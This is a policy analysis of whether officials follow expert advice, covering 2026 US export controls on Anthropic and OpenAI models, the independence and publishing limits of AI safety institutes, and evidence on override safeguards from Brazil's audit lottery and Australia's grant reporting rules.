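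OpenAI's notice does not identify the agency that examined the model or the official who made the request, and it gives no reason. The request is the only record of advice, and the official may have based it on a test, a briefing from the company or neither. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had seen the government shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). Given that threat, OpenAI's consent resembles de facto licensing more than free cooperation.

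The two launches are also relevant to whether the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks denied that the export controls were related to this dispute.

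OpenAI had no such quarrel, yet officials restrained its model too, which is some evidence of a general worry about hacking abilities. But they treated OpenAI more mildly, making a request before launch, whereas they gave Anthropic an ultimatum after launch. Fable 5 was already in public use, which might explain the difference without any grudge. Test results for both models, judged against the same threshold, would allow a proper comparison, but the government has published neither the results nor the threshold. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI policy, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness about national security.

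### Bypass or override

| Decision | Examination on record | Advice on record | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government tests before release; Amazon's tests after it | None published | Lutnick | Possible use by foreign military intelligence |
| 26 June: Mythos 5 returns to approved organisations | Commerce review, office unknown | None published | Lutnick | Progress in talks and suitable safeguards |
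| 26 June: GPT-5.6 limited to partners | Briefing from OpenAI; any tests unknown | None published | OpenAI, at the request of unnamed officials | None published |
| 30 June: controls withdrawn | CAISI tests of old and new safeguards | Favourable findings, as Anthropic reported them | Lutnick | Anthropic's security commitments |
| 8 July: GPT-5.6 cleared for broad launch | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed officials | Unknown |

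The 12 June order is closer to a bypass than to any other form of departure from technical advice. An open override requires a contrary recommendation on record, and the nearest thing to one is the claim that the government had approved Fable 5's release. Even if that claim is true, the approval came before Amazon's finding, and an official who changes course because of new evidence is not rejecting the earlier advice.

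The evidence for a bypass comes mainly from the speed of the decision and from Kessler's testimony. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee there was no interagency review before the letter. He said none was needed, because an is-informed letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. CAISI's only known assessment of the disputed safeguards came after Lutnick had already acted on them. Because he had already taken a position, a critical report would have embarrassed him, but the report was favourable and he accepted it.

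However, Kessler also testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for it and named CAISI. He may have meant that CAISI had advised Lutnick before the letter, or only that CAISI normally does such work.

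The NSA may have advised Lutnick too. The Washington Post reported that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic ended that company's access when the government asked. If the NSA recommended controls in writing, Lutnick followed one expert body while leaving another out.

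The Post's account relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. The NSA reportedly complained about who had access to Mythos, so its advice might have had little to do with the weakness in Fable 5 that officials cited to Anthropic.

A written assessment by CAISI or the NSA, dated before 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, would change the judgement. If it recommended controls, the order followed expert advice. If it opposed them, Lutnick overrode it, and the government has withheld the advice since. If it only described what the model could do, it was advice without a recommendation. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the bodies that had prepared them,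 and the time when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted a reply by 26 June. In July members of the House were still asking Kessler who had done the analysis.

No evidence suggests that anyone altered CAISI's findings on the safeguards, but it remains possible because the centre belongs to Lutnick's department and reported them while that department was negotiating a settlement. Drafts and emails could rule out any alteration, as they could in the Australian grants cases.

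### Using export controls to recall a model

The main legal objection is that a person who uses an AI model over the internet may not be receiving an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never sees its source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

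Commerce could answer that access is enough to copy a model, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train a new model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using this method, called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

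Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order restricted foreign nationals from all countries. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying such technologies. The Atlantic Council objects that export controls usually target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and are a poor tool for taking a public service offline.

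Legal opinion was not unanimous. In the first days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also suggested that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This reading would avoid the argument about release, since a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers would help make.

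The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are informational materials. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left a court much less to decide. Anthropic's most advanced products were offline, and a lawsuit would have taken longer than negotiation. It also needed the goodwill of the officials who would review its next model. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Such letters also leave the next developer without a public rule to follow or a precedent to cite.

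### The unpublished framework

The 60-day period in the June order ended on 1 August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details.

Without the framework, outsiders have only the June order as a guide to who does what. They do not know whether CAISI runs any of the tests, whether anyone may delay a launch after the 30 days, or what happens when the NSA and CAISI disagree. The order allows officials to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require officials to tell Congress.

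This secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from measuring overrides. Officials with clearance can still compare a test result with a secret threshold, but reporters and most legislators will see only whether a launch happened.

The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could use the choice of trusted partners to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The article presents this as a hypothetical and gives no evidence that it has happened. While the list of partners and the reasons for choosing them stay private, the framework's critics cannot show abuse, and its defenders cannot show that officials apply the same standard to every company.

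### Chip exports

Decisions on exporting advanced AI chips could in principle provide a better record, because the same bureau controls them under an established process. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that had capped chip exports country by country and would have created a control category for model weights. The department said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review essay. This documents the decision and a reason for it, but to call it an override, a researcher would also need the advice that the bureau's specialists and the other departments gave beforehand.

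Individual licences should leave that kind of evidence, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, and their written positions on a shipment of chips to China could be compared with the final decision. But federal law generally keeps licence files confidential, and outsiders tend to learn of a sale from the president or the manufacturer. Press reports that unnamed officials had misgivings are not a recommendation, so a sale the president approves despite those misgivings cannot count as a documented override.

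## The independence of government AI safety institutes

In early June 2026, days before the commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models, officials told his department's testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Outsiders therefore have no published report to help them check whether he followed the centre's advice. An institute inside government can still give advice that ministers cannot easily shape or suppress. This depends on who appoints and removes its head, who funds it, whom its staff answer to, how it gets access to models, whether it may publish, and whether it issues recommendations or only findings.

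The table applies these six tests to the American centre, the British institute and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The last column shows how decisions are more likely to depart from advice when a body is weak on that test.

| Test | American centre | British institute | EU AI Office | Likely departure if weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors | Commission official | Altered advice |
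| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget | Bypass |
| Reporting line | Commerce Department, and informally the White House | Science department | European Commission | Altered advice |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it | Bypass |
| Publication | No model evaluations since June 2026 | Publishes research and some advice | Confidentiality rules apply | Withheld advice |
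| Recommendations | No formal role in release decisions | Findings only, under its founding terms | Assessor and decision-maker are one institution | Advice without a recommendation |

### Appointment and removal of the head

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the American centre. Burns lasted four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. One reasonable objection to the appointment was that a recent Anthropic employee would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic and its rivals, but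 the department did not give that as its reason.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. Straight Arrow News reported in *Third AI leader out in a year* that the Commerce Department might name a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News found that the department still had not named one and that the head of the centre's parent agency was also serving as acting director.

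Nobody has produced evidence that these departures changed an evaluation. They are more likely to affect the next director, who will know how quickly the job can end and may soften a draft before anyone asks, leaving no record of an instruction. A government can also appoint a director who already agrees with it, as the health secretary did with his vaccine advisers, in which case there may be no disagreement to record.

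Britain's AI Security Institute has also changed leaders. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. British ministers don't normally hire and fire officials in their own departments, so a minister who wanted a new director would have to work through the civil service. The head of the EU AI Office has the same job protection as other Commission officials, but the Commission can move them to other posts.

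### Budget

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two funding comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

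A small budget makes officials more likely to bypass an institute, even if nobody intends it. Testing takes skilled people and time, and an official who has to act this week will not wait a month for results. Funding may also affect what the testers find. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This may reflect a difference in funding, but the American testers may have reported weaknesses privately, and companies choose what to include in such documents.

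The UK's November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not give the institute's share. The institute's funding is generous, but it is not secure because it comes from the government whose policies its findings might embarrass.

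### Reporting line

The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, moved the centre closer to that mission by renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that governments had used national security as a cover for regulation and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025) announced that the centre would stay inside the agency and become industry's main contact in government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists a further duty, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore had to both test American companies' models and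 defend those companies abroad. These duties fit together awkwardly, but the centre went on testing models and nobody has shown that its tests became more lenient.

The White House later became involved in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that around April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

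A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. The Associated Press also reported an argument that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports the argument about influence. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export-control order, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on the outcome. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders with access to the president decided the matter among themselves. A testing team inside the White House would be harder to bypass. The argument about money has less support so far, because the centre's annual budget was still $10 million in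 November, about seven months after Lutnick's invitation.

Close ties to the head of government need not compromise an institute. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce reports directly to the prime minister.

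The American arrangement is riskier because it is informal. A reviewer knows where to look for drafts and replies when staff answer formally to one office, but if they also take calls from another, a disagreement over a finding may never be written down. Auditors could reconstruct the Australian sports grant decisions largely because the minister's office and the agency had exchanged emails. Cairncross's position adds to the concern because he was also one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing.

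Other governments have placed their institutes further from ministers. South Korea put its institute inside a state research organisation, and Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. This separation makes it harder for a minister's aide to press for changes to a draft, but also makes the findings easier to ignore.

### Access to models

Neither the American centre nor the British institute can require a developer to hand over a model. The American agreements with developers provide for evaluations before release and assessments afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Commerce Department renegotiated the original 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan. Later in May 2026, it removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft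 and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

A tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to strengthen the American centre. But a developer that expects a bad result can delay access or offer an incomplete version of the model, and a minister must then decide without a proper evaluation. An outside observer counting such cases would record this as a bypass, even though the minister may have wanted the advice.

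British access also depends partly on the US government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (Narayan, 2026). The wording suggests that access had been in doubt, though by the time of the statement the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. American officials may have had a say because Trump's June order gives them a part in choosing which trusted partners see a covered model early.

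The EU has the strongest powers to obtain access to AI models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluators therefore depend much less on a company's goodwill, although they still need enough skilled staff to use the access.

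### The right to publish

The instruction to the American centre covered public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes it as a pause while the administration carried out Trump's June order. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share its results within the government.

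Security is a sound reason to withhold accounts of how testers defeated a model's safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold their conclusions. The public could learn that a model had crossed a danger threshold, or that the testers had advised delay, without learning how to misuse the model. The instruction did not distinguish between the two kinds of information, and the pause was still in force five months later, according to ABC News.

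The centre can still publish guidance on how to test models, but it cannot publish the results of its own tests. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. The test results are a form of advice, and because they are withheld, outsiders will have no way of knowing if Lutnick ever releases a model against the centre's findings.

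In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of the institute's November letter aloud to MPs and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. This was unusually open, but it is a weak test of the institute's freedom, because the letter's warning supported Burnham's plan to make AI safety the centrepiece of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. A letter criticising his government's inaction would be a stronger test, and the institute has no statutory right to publish one.

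Companies can also restrict what the public sees. In the same session, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The AI Act requires EU officials to protect trade secrets, so much of what the AI Office learns will probably stay confidential too.

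### Recommendations or findings

In May 2025, Lutnick described the American centre's purpose by imagining a company asking, "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it". Testers cannot answer that question without a rule about how much danger is acceptable, and the government has not published one. Under its founding terms, the British institute cannot certify any model as safe. Neither body has a formal role in deciding whether a model is released, so a minister can accept all the testers' findings and still go ahead as planned.

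Burnham's response to the November letter is an example. In the passages he read out, the institute's directors wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The passages contain a grave warning but no proposal. Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement (human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit) and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies.

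Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek agreement abroad before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Delaying the law did not override the warning in the letter, which had not asked for one, though some readers of the letter will think a law was the obvious response. Burnham could reasonably say that he had acted on the institute's advice.

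British ministers had not settled on a position before the letter arrived. In September the government had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament to better protect operators of essential services against a loss of control over AI. One possible change would help identify and report near misses. The bill concerns the security of those services and would not give ministers a general power to stop a model's release.

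Ministers do not have to answer the institute's findings. After dismissing its drugs adviser David Nutt, the government adopted principles that commit ministers to explain publicly why they reject scientific advice, but these do not cover scientists whom the government employs. An outside adviser like Nutt therefore has a better claim to a public explanation than the institute's researchers do.

In the EU, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluates models, and the Commission decides what to do about them. If senior officials rejected a restriction that the Office's staff had recommended, the disagreement would be internal, and researchers would probably never find out about it. The main outside check is the independent scientific panel, which can send alerts to the Office.

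### Responses in Congress

On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the publishing ban. Budd (2026) accepted much of the administration's case, praising the National Security Agency's expertise and agreeing that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published reviews of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. He asked the administration to let the centre keep working alongside the agency and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". This wording lets the administration decide what is possible, so the letter puts little pressure on it. In August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

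The bills go further, though mostly on money and legal status. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million and make the centre a separate part of the Commerce Department. Large developers would have to hire a private auditor licensed by the centre, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Transformer reported in the summer that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

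Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business can conflict with safety testing. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience. But any of these departments would have its own interests, and its secretary would also be a presidential appointee.

Writing the centre into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, and a stable institution might attract better staff. But as Transformer describes them, neither bill would give the director a fixed term, guarantee a right to publish, or require the commerce secretary to reply to a finding. The licensing proposal could make the director easier to dismiss, because a centre that licensed auditors would exercise executive power and would probably fall under the *Slaughter* ruling on removal at will.

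## What happened when safeguards against override were tried

The bills in Congress would protect the American testing centre mainly with money and legal status. Governments elsewhere have tried more direct safeguards against override: outside audits, written reasons, publication, reports to the legislature, and taking the decision away from the politician. The evidence on audits is the strongest, because Brazil used a lottery to choose which local governments to inspect. Australia's evidence on reasons and reports is weaker, because it introduced its new rules across the federal government at once, leaving no comparison group. Its published records do show how ministers responded to the older rules. The evidence on political vetoes over research grants is weaker still, consisting of only a few known cases.

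### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities to audit by random draw, held alongside the national lottery and watched by journalists and party representatives. Ten to fifteen federal auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts and inspecting building works. The federal comptroller's office then put a summary online and sent the findings to prosecutors, local legislators and the media. Auditors found that one municipality in Bahia had paid R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work. Investigators later learned that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

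Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, asked whether voters punished mayors for findings like these. They studied 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run for re-election in 2004, and counted the instances of rigged procurement, diverted money and inflated invoices in each report. Among mayors with the same number of violations, they compared those audited before the election with those audited after it. Only voters in the first group could take the findings into account, and the lottery had decided which group each municipality was in.

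On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, but the effect depended heavily on what the auditors found. Where they found two violations, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance by 7 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and where they found three, by almost 14 points. In places with one local radio station, an audit before the election lowered the chance by 11 points if it found two violations and raised it by 17 if it found none. Voters apparently expected some corruption and changed their votes only when the news was worse or better than that. The lottery randomised the timing of audits but not the level of corruption or the presence of a radio station, so these comparisons are less secure than the average. They held after adjustment for differences in education, population and political competition.

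By February 2015 the programme had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which had been drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities facing a repeat audit with those facing their first. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in places that had been audited before. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits nearby, since each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent where local media could carry the news. The auditors had found that 30 per cent of the money they checked was diverted, which would be about R$4.5 million a year for an average municipality. Avis and colleagues estimated that the audits saved R$567,000 of that, or roughly an eighth, including the effect on neighbours.

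The savings came mostly from fear of legal penalties. An earlier audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' choices to the data, in which the threat of legal penalties explained 72 per cent of the fall in corruption and elections explained much less. The 72 per cent depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with the increase in legal action. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, meaning irregularities caused by poor administration rather than corruption.

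Avis and colleagues summarise two other cases, which suggest that the risk of an audit matters as much as the audit itself. In 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 per cent. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports released just before an election reduced corruption only briefly.

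### From mayors to ministers

Brazil's audits reduced fraud by mayors mainly through the threat of conviction, but a minister who overrides expert advice is seldom committing a crime. An audit of a national grant scheme or of a decision on an AI model would usually expose a lawful choice that looks bad, which is closer to the mismanagement that Brazil's audits failed to reduce. Brazil's auditors also worked for the federal government, over which a small-town mayor had no power, whereas a national audit office examines the government that funds it.

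The voters' response probably carries over better, but only under certain conditions. Brazilian voters reacted to a simple finding about their own mayor, which local radio broadcast shortly before they voted. A report that a minister departed from a testing institute's advice is harder to judge, and many voters may agree with the minister.

The lottery itself is easier to copy. Australian federal auditors choose schemes partly in response to complaints, so a minister who runs an obscure scheme can reasonably expect not to be audited. Choosing some schemes at random would make that less certain, and would also give an estimate of the override rate that isn't based mainly on scandals. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, a 10 per cent rise in the chance of an audit cut corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors. The effect on lawful overrides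 is unlikely to be as large, for the reasons already given.

### Australia's written reasons and quarterly reports

Australian ministers had a duty to report some of their overrides well before the sports grants affair. Part of an ANAO audit in 2011–12 covered ministers' decisions not to follow departmental advice. The duty did not prevent what happened in the regional fund, partly because officials recommended such large pools of projects that ministers seldom had to depart from their advice.

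The Australian Department of Finance's *Commonwealth Grants Rules and Principles 2024* replaced the older rules on 1 October 2024. Officials must now sort applications by whether they meet the selection criteria fully, partly or not at all, tell the minister which ones the budget can cover, and recommend rejecting any that meet none of the criteria. Ministers already had to record why they approved a grant. They must now also record why they refused one that officials had recommended, along with any conflict of interest. According to the department's *Summary of changes*, ministers used to report once a year on grants they had approved against advice. They must now do so as soon as practicable, and the finance minister presents the reports to Parliament each quarter.

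The Department of Finance's *Briefing and reporting changes* sets out which decisions trigger each duty:

| Officials' advice | Minister's decision | Must record reasons | Must report, for tabling in Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes | Only if in the minister's own electorate |
| Approve | Refuse | Yes | No |
| Reject | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| Reject | Refuse | No | No |
| No recommendation | Approve | Yes | Only if in the minister's own electorate |
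| No recommendation | Refuse | No | No |

The weakness that the regional fund exposed remains. Suppose 300 projects apply and the budget covers 100. Officials recommend the best 100, recommend rejecting 20 that meet no criterion, and say nothing about the other 180. The minister could refuse all the recommended projects and choose 100 of the 180. The minister would have to write down reasons, but none would reach Parliament except those for projects in the minister's own electorate. Because officials now have to identify the projects that the budget would cover, an auditor could reconstruct the departure from advice more easily, but Parliament would learn of it only if an auditor looked.

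Ministers also do not have to report refusals. The minister who turned down 14 of the 54 projects recommended in the Growing Regions Program would now have to record the reasons, but would still not have to report them.

The rule about a minister's own electorate also applies only to the minister who signs. The Department of Finance's *Grants* (2025), a briefing for a Senate hearing, describes a grant in the electorate of Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, who asked an assistant minister, Patrick Gorman, to make the decision. Handing over the decision was a sensible way to avoid a conflict of interest, but it meant that neither man had to report the grant. Gorman asked for it to be tabled anyway, but the finance minister's office or department left his letter out of the August 2025 documents by mistake, and the finance minister had to table them again in September.

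The main rules do not bind corporate bodies such as Sport Australia, which are legally separate from the government. The parliamentary committee on public accounts saw no reason for this exemption, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword*. A separate rule covers ministers who decide such bodies' grants, and the Australian Government (2025) brought it closer to the 2024 rules from July 2025. Under that rule, the minister may delete information from the copy that Parliament sees if publishing it would breach privacy law, another law or the terms of the grant. The public body making the grant normally drafts those terms, which makes the last exception broad.

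Yee-Fui Ng, a law academic at Monash University, sees two further gaps in the rules (Schulz, 2025, *Federal poll prompts fresh grants scrutiny*). Ministers and officials face no sanction for breaking the rules, and the rules do not cover federal money sent through the states. Ng's example is a commuter car park programme promised at the 2019 election, in which 77 per cent of the car parks were in electorates the Coalition then held.

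### What ministers reported

In 2021 ministers reported five grants that they had approved after officials recommended rejection, according to the Department of Finance's *Report of grants approved by a Minister* (2024). The grants totalled about A$214,000, and the smallest was A$7,533 for a sunshade over a community swimming pool. The five did not include any of the 173 approvals without a high score in the regional fund's fifth round that year, because officials had recommended the whole pool of applications.

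The 2022 list also had five entries, and another, apparently for 2023, had three. That makes 13 reported overrides in three years, together worth about A$1.4 million. In 2024–25 alone, federal bodies reported awarding 71,066 grants worth A$20.49 billion. We can't calculate an override rate because nobody has published how many of the grants ministers decided personally, or in how many of those cases officials had advised against the grant.

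All 13 fall under the older rules. The first quarterly report, for October to December 2024, reached Parliament on 27 February 2025, and others followed in August and September. The Department of Finance briefing gives these dates but not the total number of decisions disclosed. A rise in that number could mean either that ministers were overriding advice more often or that officials had begun to recommend rejection more clearly.

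The reasons ministers gave range from a real argument to almost nothing. In 2021 officials thought a group of landholders on a New South Wales river had given too little detail to receive A$55,000 for improving water flow. The resources and water minister, Keith Pitt, replied that the landholders were not experienced grant writers and had shown a clear need, and that the officials managing the grant could deal with the risks. A critic can dispute those reasons, as well as the ones the attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, gave for two grants towards the legal costs of recovering abducted children. She acknowledged her department's warning that the cases had little prospect of success, but gave more weight to the benefit to the applicants and the low cost.

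A year later, after a change of government, Dreyfus approved five legal assistance grants against advice. The Department of Finance's *Summary of decisions where ministers have approved grants* (2024) gives near-identical statements for all five. They name the scheme and cite the attorney-general's discretion under the guidelines, but don't give his reasons for using it. Legal confidentiality might explain some of the brevity, but Cash had given reasons without naming the applicants. Requiring ministers to explain their decisions evidently does not get them to give reasons unless someone checks the quality of the explanations.

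Ministers' later reasons were mixed. The veterans' affairs minister, Matt Keogh, funded the restoration of a statue that officials considered ineligible because it commemorated an individual. He said Queensland towns often use a figure where southern towns would build a cenotaph. Ed Husic, the industry minister, supported a battery materials project partly because it "supported a Government policy priority", a reason that would apply to many projects.

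### Rules or a change of government

Labor replaced the Coalition in May 2022 and changed the grant rules more than two years later. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, presented the change as a response to the Coalition's record, including the sports grants and the regional fund. The public accounts committee complained that the previous government had accepted its proposal to make decision-makers follow grant guidelines but had not carried it out. The Australian Government (2024) agreed to adopt the proposal in the new rules. A government that campaigns against its opponents' grants has a reason to behave differently regardless of the rules, at least for a while.

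Spending patterns did change. Katina Curtis, writing in The Nightly before the 2025 election, found that discretionary grants before the 2022 election had heavily favoured Coalition seats. In early 2025, Labor's spending gave about A$127 million more to Liberal and National seats than to Labor ones. But many of Labor's programmes were for regional infrastructure, and the Coalition held much of regional Australia, so the totals are weak evidence of whether ministers followed advice.

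A fairer test would compare Labor's own decisions before and after 1 October 2024, to keep the governing party the same. Auditors have the access to do this, but the ANAO has delayed a report on federal grants, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmakers urged to eschew grants ‘beauty contests’*. A white paper on earlier audits across Australia found that by 2022–24 governments had rules on most of the problems auditors had identified, but applied them only partly and unevenly, according to SmartyGrants' *Same failures, different decade*.

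Governments of either party can also be slow to publish advice. In the sports grants affair, auditors doubted that the minister had authority over the money, but the attorney-general at the time, Christian Porter, advised in a letter that the minister did. A former senator, Rex Patrick, asked for the letter under freedom of information law. The request took five years and cost the government A$400,000 in legal fees, Schulz reports, and spanned the terms of several attorneys-general. The letter became public in 2025, almost three years after the government that had relied on it left office.

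### Removing a veto in Australia

The Australian Research Council funds university research on the advice of academic reviewers, and until 2024 the education minister made the final decision on its grants. In 2017 and 2018 the minister, Simon Birmingham, refused to fund 11 humanities projects that the council had recommended, worth A$4.2 million in total. The public found out only in October 2018, when senators questioned the council's officials. Birmingham's successor, Dan Tehan, then promised to disclose any future refusals.

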